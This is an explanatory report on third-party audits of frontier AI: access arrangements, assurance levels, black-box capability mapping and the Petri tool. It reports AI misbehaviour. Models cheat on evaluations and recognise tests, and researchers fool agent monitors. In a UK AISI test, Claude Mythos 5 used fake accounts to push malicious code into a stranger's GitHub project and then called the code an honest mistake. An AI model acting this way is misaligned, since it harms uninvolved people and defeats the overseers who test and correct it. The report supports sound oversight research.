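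To learn more about what would happen if Halden's model were stolen, the auditor can retrain a copy on a small set of examples in which it answers dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves harmful abilities accessible. If the copy gives good instructions after an afternoon of retraining, the model's refusals would not stop a competent thief. If experts retrain it for weeks and it still makes basic mistakes, the auditor has good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, though a more skilled team might succeed.

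Even then, no one can yet read a complete list of a model's abilities from its weights. The auditor may also be studying the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers run many versions at once, including research models and versions for particular customers, which may have different safeguards. A careful study of Halden's public model would reveal nothing about a less restricted one it had built for a drug company.

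Outsiders can download the weights of some models, including several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. But the weights do not come with the training data or the developer's test records.

### Records, training data and staff

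Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a company developed and uses its system. An auditor could learn from Halden's test records whether the company based its claim on a test with the filter on or off, and whether staff ran the test once or ran it eight times and reported the best result. The auditor could also check whether the training data contained the test questions, which would make a good score on them meaningless, and whether Halden had removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the data, as it may have promised.

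The Frontier Model Forum notes that documents describe how a developer meant its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. An assessor who wants to rerun a test may need the exact questions, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, and the Forum says developers often find these difficult to provide.

Interviews can reveal things that staff never wrote down, for example that an engineer turned off the filter for two weeks to fix a fault. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) present an assessment method that combines interviews with a study of data, models and test results. They tried it on a private company's document-sorting tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and found early signs that it could identify problems specific to each. Those systems are far simpler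 than a frontier model, but combining the two kinds of evidence makes sense for both, because a careful process can still produce an unsafe product and a good test result does not show whether the company could repeat it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an example of what an auditor can uncover by questioning a company. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models took on their own that helped cause a later catastrophe. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not pushed the model to make its reasoning look harmless. Anthropic at first reported that such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts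 of its report.

METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is weak evidence about a whole company. A follow-up question can correct an honest mistake, as it did here, but it is much less likely to expose a lie, because the people answering can lie again.

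### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor at a higher level sees more, spends longer and takes less on trust. The costs in the table are Brundage and colleagues' own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Scope | Typical access | Duration and cost | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
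| 1: limited | One system and the decisions about it | Several versions of the model, its reasoning, filters that the auditor can turn off, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | No glaring problems, provided the company's statements are true |
| 2: moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Grey-box access, removable safeguards, some training data, records of incidents and decisions, staff from several departments | Months; $1 million or more | The company did what it claimed in the areas sampled |
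| 3: high | Everything the company does | White-box access to all models, the training data, internal messages about safety, all relevant staff | Several years; several million dollars a year | The conclusion is very likely true, barring sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Everything, including the computing hardware | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat |

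At Level 1, Halden's auditor could report that three weeks of testing had uncovered no way to get serious help with a biological weapon. At Level 2, the auditor could add that the team had rerun Halden's tests and that staff had followed the release rules for this model. Neither auditor could rule out that Halden had secretly trained another version without safeguards. A Level 3 auditor would probably notice a large secret training run by checking how Halden used its computers. A Level 4 auditor should notice even a fairly small one.

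Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected Level 2 to become practical by mid-year and thought Levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. They acknowledge that some other professions would not count Level 1 work as an audit.

The levels are useful because they require auditors to state what they took on trust. But each level combines things that do not always go together, such as time and access. An auditor might have full access to the weights for a week, or spend a year reading documents without running the model. An audit under the Illinois law, which does not mention running models, might not fit any level neatly. Readers would need to know what the auditor saw as well as the level.

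### What METR and Apollo Research have received

Casper and colleagues found that, as of January 2024, outside evaluators had received black-box access and limited documents, such as short public descriptions of a model. Brundage and colleagues reported that by January 2026, in pilots with developers, METR and Apollo Research had also received reasoning text, model versions without safeguards, some internal documents, private assurances from companies and one staff interview. Evaluators rarely got a model more than a few weeks before its launch.

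METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 was one of these pilots. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic later let METR discuss the results with Apollo for METR's review of the sabotage report.

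For that review, which took about ten weeks, METR read Anthropic's unredacted report and a draft of the company's internal critique. METR agreed that the risk was low but published several disagreements, including that Anthropic had overstated how well it could rule out the model recognising safety tests. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count the review among the first Level 1 audits.

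Auditors gained wider access in 2026. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in March, METR (2026) again received the unredacted report and an internal critique, and also got answers to more than two dozen questions. Its May report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also drew on details of how staff used the companies' internal models. The main conclusion, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

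A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, much as they can read a model's reasoning. METR's *Updates* describes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses. Auditors could not have tested these monitors by sending requests to a public chatbot.

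Developers have answered part of the 2024 criticism by letting a few evaluators see reasoning, internal documents and working safety systems. White-box access remained very limited at the start of 2026, so there is little public evidence of how much more an outside auditor would find with access to a model's weights. The most informative outside work so far has relied on internal systems and documents, partly because those are what companies have been willing to share.

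### When better access was not enough

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate ranged from about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, to 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, to more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on test scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

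The incidents that OpenAI had told METR about also reassured it. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, the monitoring would probably catch something worse. Events soon weakened that argument. OpenAI had not been monitoring the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and it did not notice the cryptocurrency spending, which happened on the day METR published its evaluation, until September.

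METR had also warned that if later models misbehaved less, they might have improved or might have learned to evade the monitors. It thought this was "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm". An auditor would need access to the monitoring systems themselves, which OpenAI granted for the exercise METR published in October.

### Who can change an evaluator's report

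Companies often ask to read a report before an evaluator publishes it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone. It still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

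Other reports have also left out material. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had cut from one report after a company review, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions, but readers had less evidence with which to check them.

For the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic tried a better arrangement by showing METR the text with and without redactions and asking it to comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. METR found them reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one. Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication but made no changes.

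The four companies in METR's study had no right to approve the final report, according to the commentary *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. But METR did not attribute some findings to particular companies. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who has compared different kinds of outside assessment, says the report was deliberately made very hard to use for comparing developers. Companies may share more when their rivals cannot use the results against them. Such a report suits a legislator who wants to know how dangerous the industry is, but it does not help a hospital choose between two models.

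### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. Rivals could copy a training method, so Anthropic removed details of its data filtering and training methods from the public sabotage report. Developers also worry that someone could steal the model weights. Some information is itself hazardous, such as a test transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants developers to give assessors only the information they need and to protect training data and weights.

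The developer usually decides what is necessary, and companies sometimes impose broader restrictions than their reasons for secrecy support. The risk of theft is a reason not to let an auditor take the weights away, but the auditor could still test them at Halden's offices. Trade secrets are a reason to redact the published report, but not necessarily the auditor's copy.

A company deciding whether to share its weights would also want to know how secure the auditor is and how it has handled attacks. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model a random animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on that evaluation see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions without revealing secrets. Even so, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they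 obtained no sensitive information.

### Ways to inspect without taking a copy

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. Halden's auditor would send Halden's computers a program that would retrain a copy of the model, test it on dangerous requests, return the scores and delete the copy. According to the paper, auditors could use every white-box technique it lists this way, except copying the weights.

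Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" studies a competitor's secrets but takes no part in business decisions that could exploit them. Halden could let two biologists read the most dangerous transcripts in a locked room while the rest of the audit team saw only the scores. Contracts could make auditors liable for leaks. Halden might also have to exclude some foreign specialists, because export controls can bar it from showing them certain information.

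An auditor working on Halden's computers also has to keep its test requests secret. If Halden recorded the 400 requests, it could train the next model to refuse exactly those. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the developer from watching, and report that companies often will not promise to keep evaluators' data out of training.

A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. Halden would load its model, the auditor would load the questions, and only the results they had agreed to release would come out. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has tested such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. An enclave would not show the auditor whether Halden had loaded the same model it sells.

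If a developer still refuses access, the auditor must decide how to treat the missing evidence. Shlegeris points out that an auditor who makes a best guess rewards companies for hiding bad news, while one who assumes the worst may lose credibility. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies, initially gave Google a poor score for security because it had disclosed little, and this made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. Halden's auditor could avoid both problems by reporting that the chatbot refused all 400 requests and that Halden did not allow anyone to test the model without its filter.

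## Mapping an unfamiliar system's abilities by querying it

Halden's auditor sent 400 requests and learned only that the chatbot refused them all. An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier results can learn much more from far fewer queries, at least about simple systems. Siddharth Srivastava, Pulkit Verma and colleagues at Arizona State University have studied how to do this with an AI agent that someone else built and whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. They aim to produce a written description of what the agent can do, under what conditions, and with what effects.

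*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) gives the example of a customer who wants a robot to deliver groceries. The customer could ask a human courier whether it is all right to bring refrigerated food in an ordinary bag, and would worry if the courier said yes in summer. Most robots cannot answer such a question, so the researchers' program gives the robot instructions in a simulator and records what happens.

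### How the querying works

The auditor begins with a vocabulary of conditions that are either true or false, such as "the package is in the truck". Each condition needs a definition precise enough for a program to check it in the simulator. The robot must report which commands it accepts, but it does not need to be able to interpret the auditor's vocabulary.

For each command, the auditor wants to know the preconditions, which must hold for the command to work, and the effects, which are the changes it makes. A command may need a condition to be true, need it to be false, or work either way, and it may then make the condition true, make it false, or leave it alone. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, since a command that needs the package to be in the truck, for example, cannot also put it there. That leaves seven options for each pairing of a command and a condition, so two commands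 and five conditions allow 7^10, or about 280 million, different descriptions of the robot.

A query consists of a starting state and a plan. For example, the truck and the package are both at the depot, and the plan is to load the package, drive to the shop and unload. The response is the number of steps the robot completed and the state it ended in. In one of the paper's examples, the program tells a delivery robot to load the same package twice. The robot loads it once and stops with the package in the truck, so any description that predicted two successful loads is wrong.

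The program chooses queries to fill one gap in the description at a time. Suppose the description is missing whether the truck must be at the depot for loading. The program writes three versions, in which the truck must be there, must not be there, or can be anywhere. It then takes two versions and searches for a starting state and plan for which they predict different results. Existing planning software can do this search. The program runs the plan on the robot and discards any version that the result contradicts. This also rules out every complete description containing that version, so the program never has to check 280 million descriptions one by one.

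Sometimes the robot cannot carry out the plan at all, and the result does not show which version is right. The program then looks for a state in which the failed command works and compares the two states condition by condition to find what was missing.

### A delivery robot in four queries

Suppose a delivery robot has a single command, "load", and the auditor's vocabulary has three conditions: the robot is at the depot, its lid is open, and its hold is full. There are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible descriptions of the command. The auditor does not know that loading works only at the depot, with the lid open and the hold empty, or that the robot closes its lid when it finishes.

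| Query | Starting state | Result of "load" | Descriptions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the depot, lid open, hold empty | Works; the lid is now closed and the hold full | 12 |
| 2 | Away from the depot, lid open, hold empty | Fails | 4 |
| 3 | At the depot, lid closed, hold empty | Fails | 2 |
| 4 | At the depot, lid open, hold full | Fails | 1 |

After the first query, the auditor knows that loading closes the lid and fills the hold, but not whether the lid had to be open or the hold empty, so there are two possibilities for each. The robot began and ended at the depot, which leaves three possibilities for location: it has to start there, it can load anywhere without moving, or loading takes it to the depot from wherever it is. Together, these give 12 combinations. Each later query changes one condition from the state that worked, so each failure can have only one cause.

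The auditor was lucky to begin with a state from which the robot succeeded. If the robot had started away from the depot with the lid closed and the hold empty, it would have failed, and 218 descriptions would have remained because the failure could have had several causes. Halden's auditor had the same difficulty with the chatbot's refusals, which could have come from ignorance, training or a filter.

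### Guarantees and reported numbers

Verma and colleagues prove that their program always finishes, never discards a correct description, and returns only descriptions that match the robot's behaviour. It may return several if no query could tell them apart. The number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of commands times the number of conditions, while the number of possible descriptions grows exponentially.

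The researchers tested the program on ten standard planning problems without giving it the rules. The smallest problem, with three commands and five conditions, took 17 queries, although it has about 4.7 trillion possible descriptions. A package-delivery problem with six commands and 18 conditions took 68, and the card game Freecell, with ten commands and 100 conditions, took 535. The program also worked on two simulated agents that reported their surroundings as pictures, using an average of 201 queries for one and 252 for the other. For these agents, the researchers first had to write software that recognised each condition in an image.

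The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The same command in the same state must always have the same result, the robot must not change during testing, the simulator must be accurate, and the auditor must be able to observe the whole state. Most importantly, the auditor's vocabulary must be able to express the rules the robot follows. If a low battery also prevented the delivery robot from loading, and the auditor had no condition for the battery, loading would sometimes work and sometimes fail from what looked like the same state.

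The choice of queries matters as much as their number. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a conference tutorial by Srivastava and Verma, describes a program that learns only from records of a robot's past deliveries. If every package in the records was brown, the program may conclude that the robot can unload only brown packages. An auditor who is allowed to read a developer's test records but not run the system could make the same kind of mistake.

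In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, 2025), language models were better at working out the rules behind hidden programs, formal languages and equations when they could choose inputs than when they only observed examples. Giving one model's chosen inputs and results to another did not provide the full benefit, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from designing the tests. If the same is true of auditors, an auditor who receives a complete set of results from the developer would still learn less than one who had designed the tests.

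### Abilities that nobody has listed

A list of commands may reveal little about what an agent can do with them. A video game agent may have only a handful of keystrokes, but a player wants to know whether it can defeat the monster. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, tried to find such abilities without being told what they were.

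The program gives the agent random tasks and records the states it passes through. It translates these states into the auditor's vocabulary and treats each change, such as a monster's death in a game, as a possible ability. It combines changes that differ only in the objects involved, then tests whether the agent can get from one chosen state to another to determine which conditions matter. One result was that a player next to a living monster can defeat it.

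Verma and colleagues also tested whether people could use these descriptions. They showed 43 people the abilities and 41 others the keystrokes, and asked both groups how the agent could get from one picture of the game to another. The people who saw the abilities answered faster and more accurately. This result is useful for audits because their reports are mostly for readers who will never run the tests themselves, though the game was simple.

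An auditor looking for dangerous abilities would have less reason to be satisfied, because the program can find only abilities that the agent uses during the recorded tasks. The proof that it eventually finds every ability the vocabulary can express assumes unlimited recordings in which every ability has some chance of appearing. If an agent can pick locks but never meets a locked door, the recordings will contain no evidence of that ability. The agents in these experiments also had no reason to hide anything.

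### When the same command has different results

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extended the method to agents whose commands can have several outcomes. In the paper's example, a café robot told to pick up an item succeeds 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time and does nothing the other 10%.

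A fixed plan no longer works as a query, because the robot might drop a plate at the second step. The auditor instead gives the robot a set of rules, such as "if your hand is empty, pick something up; if you are holding something, take it to the dishwasher". The robot follows the rules several times (five in the experiments). The program first learns which outcomes are possible and then estimates how often each occurs. In the four simulated settings that allowed a comparison, the program reached the accuracy at which an earlier method stopped improving, using at most 4% as many samples.

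The estimated probabilities are certain to become correct only as the number of repetitions grows without limit. About 95% of five-run tests will miss an outcome that occurs once in 100 attempts, so this method, like any other kind of testing, has trouble detecting rare failures.

An incomplete vocabulary can also produce an average that hides a danger. Suppose the café robot succeeds 95% of the time on dry floors and 20% of the time on wet ones, and a third of the test runs take place on wet floors. An auditor whose vocabulary has no condition for wet floors will report a success rate of 70%, which is accurate for the tests as a whole but too low for dry floors and much too high for wet ones.

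*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for discovering an agent's abilities when their outcomes are uncertain, and applies it to agents that include language models. The program keeps two descriptions of the agent. The pessimistic one covers only states in which the program has observed the agent act. The optimistic one extends each observed result to every state where the evidence does not contradict it. The program next queries the agent where the two descriptions differ.

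An auditor can compare the two descriptions to see what nobody has tested. A customer who wants to know where a cleaning robot is reliable should use the pessimistic description, which is close to what this report means by limits of safe operation. An auditor worried that an agent can break into other computers should use the optimistic one, and assume the agent can do so in any state where tests have not shown otherwise.

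### An interface that regulators could require

All these methods need a little cooperation from the developer. Verma and colleagues argued in the 2021 paper that developers could give assessors access to a simulator and keep control of their internal software, while "supporting calls for assessment and regulation". A 2024 doctoral dissertation from Arizona State, *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, says that third-party assessment should place minimal demands on the AI system, because manufacturers might not support anything more complicated. Its other three requirements are that the description be understandable and accurate and that the method work on different kinds of AI systems.

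The university is now offering to license the idea. Skysong Innovations' *Independent Audit and Assessment Framework for AI Systems* (2024) describes a specification of the queries a system should accept and the outputs it must return, along with a tool that generates the queries. It names regulatory agencies among the possible users. It also lists Srivastava and Verma as the inventors, so they may benefit financially if regulators adopt the framework.

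A specification of this kind would fill a gap in the laws. The Illinois Act does not mention running a model, and the FRONTIER Act's July text provides for access to "systems" but does not specify what an auditor may do with them. A rule could require developers to let auditors set a starting state, give an instruction, see the resulting state, and go back to try again. Halden and its auditor would then not have to negotiate each of these permissions.

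Developers might do no more than the minimum. A query interface gives only black-box access, so the auditor would miss any dangerous ability that Halden had trained its agent not to use but had not removed.

### Does it work for language-model agents?

Querying an unfamiliar system can reveal its abilities if the auditor asks a narrow enough question. Suppose Halden sells an agent that manages office files, and a client wants to know when it will delete files belonging to other people. The auditor varies four conditions: whether the storage is full, whether the file shows its owner's name, whether a manager has forbidden deletions, and whether a deadline is near. That makes 16 starting states, and testing each 20 times takes 320 runs. If the agent deletes other people's files only when the storage is full and the file doesn't show its owner's name, the client can require a name on every file.

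Even here, the auditor's vocabulary is too coarse. A manager can forbid deletions in thousands of ways, and the agent might obey a firm order but ignore a polite request. The auditor describes both as the same state, and the method assumes that an agent in the same state always behaves the same way, or at least with the same probabilities. That assumption is reasonable for a robot arm handling a plate, but a language model can respond to details that the auditor's description leaves out.

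The number of states also grows quickly as conditions are added. With 20 conditions there are more than a million states, and testing each state 20 times would take about 21 million runs. The delivery-robot method avoids this by starting from a state where the command works and changing one condition at a time. But an auditor looking for rare misbehaviour usually has no state where it occurs to start from. If the file agent deletes things only when the storage is full, the owner is unnamed and the deadline is near, an auditor who starts from an ordinary day and changes one condition at a time will never see a deletion.

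The auditor may also overlook the condition that matters. Before the attack on Hugging Face, few auditors would have included "the package store accepts notes from agents" in their vocabulary. Broad effects are easier to anticipate. An auditor could have included "the agent has exchanged data with a computer outside the test environment" and checked it against network records. That condition would have been true by May 26, when an agent first reached the internet, regardless of how it got there.

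Another obstacle is that Bramblett and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can return to any earlier state. A café with a few tables is easy to simulate, and an auditor can restore a closed set of office files to any earlier state. A convincing copy of the internet is hard to build, and testing a long-running agent that sends emails and buys things from other companies would require a much larger simulation than the office files do.

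### Petri and the search for bad behaviour

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests AI models for misbehaviour. A researcher writes a "seed" instruction in their own words, such as a request to find out whether a model will hide a mistake from its manager. An AI model called the auditor then holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the users and making up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic says testing an idea this way takes only minutes of hands-on work.

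In Petri's first large trial, researchers used 111 seed instructions to test 14 leading models and found models that deceived users, undermined human oversight and cooperated with misuse. Some also tried to report apparent wrongdoing by the fictional organizations they worked for. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* reports that Anthropic considered this generally inappropriate for current AI systems because of privacy and the danger of leaks from confused models. A fixed list of conditions might not have revealed such varied behaviour, since someone would have had to write a condition for each kind.

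Petri does not establish the range of conditions that produce a behaviour. If the judge finds deception in three conversations out of 100, the human auditor has three examples and a score, but does not know which details of those conversations caused the deception. If the judge finds none, the model may still deceive people in situations that no seed describes. The judge can also be biased, and the auditor model's messages sometimes reveal that the conversation is a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the conversations more realistic, partly to make the tests harder to recognise.

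Anthropic says it has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude models nevertheless broke into real outside systems during hacking tests in 2026. To test for that behaviour with Petri, a researcher would have had to think of a scenario in which a model believes it is in a simulation and then finds evidence that it is not. Because the auditor model makes up what the tools return, the test could have shown that a model was willing to continue, but not whether it could break into a real company.

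Anthropic has since handed Petri over to others. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which is a collaboration with the Red Team at the UK AI Security Institute and has more than 170 seeds. The handover makes Petri more suitable for third-party audits, because a developer no longer maintains the tool that outsiders use to check its models. But the built-in seeds are public, so an auditor would need to write some new ones and keep them secret.

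For language models, the mapping method lacks a first example of the misbehaviour, which Petri could supply. Suppose it finds a conversation in which Halden's agent deletes another team's file. Meridian Labs notes that Petri can roll a conversation back, so the auditor could return to the moment before the deletion and change one of the 20 conditions at a time. Running each change 20 times would take 400 runs instead of 21 million. If the deletions stop when the file names its owner and continue when the deadline is further away, the auditor has found a cause that Halden can fix. The deletions may still have other causes, and the auditor would need a new example to start looking for each one.

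## Systems that change after the audit or behave differently under test

Suppose Halden fixes its file agent, and the auditor repeats the tests and finds no deletions. A client who relies on that result assumes that the agent won't have changed by next month and that it behaves at work as it did in the test. Either assumption can be wrong even if the auditor did everything right.

### What can change, and which changes count

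Halden can alter its agent without building a new model. Further training might accidentally make the agent less likely to refuse a request. A new tool, such as email, could let a mistake once confined to one office reach other companies. Someone might rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and drop a line telling the agent to ask before deleting. Engineers might loosen a filter because it blocked too many harmless requests. Halden's own staff might also start running thousands of copies of a model that the auditor had seen only in small jobs.

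The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition is partly circular, so the bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria. The table applies the bill's wording to Halden's changes.

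| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Further training | Unclear, because the definition concerns how the developer deploys the model |
| New tool | Yes, if it calls for a new risk assessment; the bill lists new features as an example |
| New system prompt | Only if the change is significant |
| Weaker filter | Arguable; the bill does not mention filters |
| Wider internal use | Apparently not, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party |

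The gap for internal use is serious, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. An IVO would have to consider internal models in its assessments, but the definition would not require a developer to involve the IVO early.

Even in a clear case, the compliance auditor would not return before the usual yearly date, although the developer would have to publish a new disclosure. The IVO could reassess sooner if it learned that its last favourable finding no longer held, or if the Under Secretary ordered an extra assessment. The Illinois audit also runs on a fixed schedule. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft would tie the check to a model's release, which is better timing, but officials would still have to decide when an updated model counts as new. FDA change control plans avoid the problem for medical software by specifying the permitted changes and their tests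 in advance.

OpenAI's releases in 2026 show how quickly a yearly audit can become outdated. UK AISI published tests of GPT-5.5 in the spring. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 in June, followed it with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in September, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. An auditor who finished examining GPT-5.5 in May would not owe another report until May 2027. The auditor's findings about the company would last longer, since a safety chief who had no power to delay a release in May probably still had none in September.

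### Retesting only what may have changed

Auditing everything again after each update would be slow and expensive. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, adapted the Arizona State querying method to agents that have changed since an auditor last described them. The auditor starts with the old description and a few records of what the agent does now. A program finds where the records contradict the description and queries the agent only about those points. This took far fewer queries than starting again, and the number of queries rose in proportion to how much the agent had changed.

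The delivery robot could originally load a package only at the depot, with its lid open and its hold empty. After an update, a record shows it loading a package in a customer's street and staying there. The old rules about the lid and the hold still fit the record, so the auditor reopens only the rule about location. Three possibilities remain: the robot must be away from the depot to load, it can load anywhere, or it can load anywhere but always ends up away from the depot. The auditor puts the robot at the depot and tells it to load. The result would be different in each case, so one query is enough, whereas mapping the command from scratch took four.

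The saving depends on what the records show. If the update also let the robot load with its lid closed, but no record showed this, the auditor would have no reason to check the lid.

Language models rarely meet the querying method's assumptions, and training can adjust weights throughout a network, so an auditor cannot safely assume that unchecked behaviours have stayed the same. Rechecking only some behaviours works better when the change is to the software around the model. If Halden adds an email tool without changing the weights, the auditor can keep the old results on what the model knows about pathogens and concentrate on what the agent does with email.

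### Continuous auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the faster-changing parts of a company more often. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review. Automated tests would run continuously on whatever changes fastest, such as the settings of a model that customers use online.

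Halden's auditor could send the chatbot the same 400 dangerous requests every night. If the chatbot refused all 400 on Monday and answered 12 on Tuesday, someone at Halden probably loosened a filter or swapped the model, and the auditor could promptly ask about it. Halden could also send the auditor a daily digital fingerprint of its weights, system prompt and filter settings. This short code changes whenever the files do, so the auditor would know that something had changed without seeing the files, though the code would not prove that the chatbot customers use was running on those files.

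Nightly tests are cheap to run, but a fixed set of requests soon becomes recognisable. The tests also cover only the product that receives the requests, so they would not have detected the message board inside OpenAI's test computers.

### How often models recognise a test

A model can also mislead an auditor without changing. If it suspects that its surroundings are fake, which researchers call simulation awareness, it may attack more freely than it would in real life because it thinks no one can get hurt. The test then exaggerates the danger. If the model suspects that someone is checking its conduct, which is called evaluation awareness, it may behave better than usual, and the test understates the danger.

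*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell tests from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic reported that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested. Its researchers concluded that the model's better behaviour under observation was not malicious. That may be right, but whatever the motive, an auditor's tests may not show how the model behaves unobserved.

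A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, so counting how often it mentions a test underestimates how often it suspects one. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that researchers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic also described Mythos 5's awareness of tests as significant and not always put into words.

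### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In late July 2026, UK AISI tested how well seven models could hack simulated networks to find a hidden piece of data, called a flag. It left internet access on and turned off the models' cyber safeguards so that it could measure their full abilities. On July 28, according to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

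In ten of its 122 trials, the institute found a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 trials.

In the worst trial, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project there that belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 got around GitHub's sign-up checks and submitted malicious code to the project. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches the target through software the target installs. It made several fake accounts and used them to press the developer to accept the code. When an outside programmer warned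 that the code was malicious, the model called it an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried to add it again. The developer never approved the code, and the model stopped only when it reached the trial's length limit, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI found no real harm.

AISI had also mistakenly forbidden access, in some of the tasks, to the network needed for the intended solution, so a model that obeyed the instructions could not solve the task as designed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten trials with this fault. A fairer task might have led to fewer violations, but a faulty instruction does not seem to excuse attacking a stranger.

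### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. To test whether it attacked because it believed this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack without an internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI, October 2026).

When a long task outgrows a model's working memory, software replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the developer was outside the exercise and that the internet was live. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would hurt a real person.

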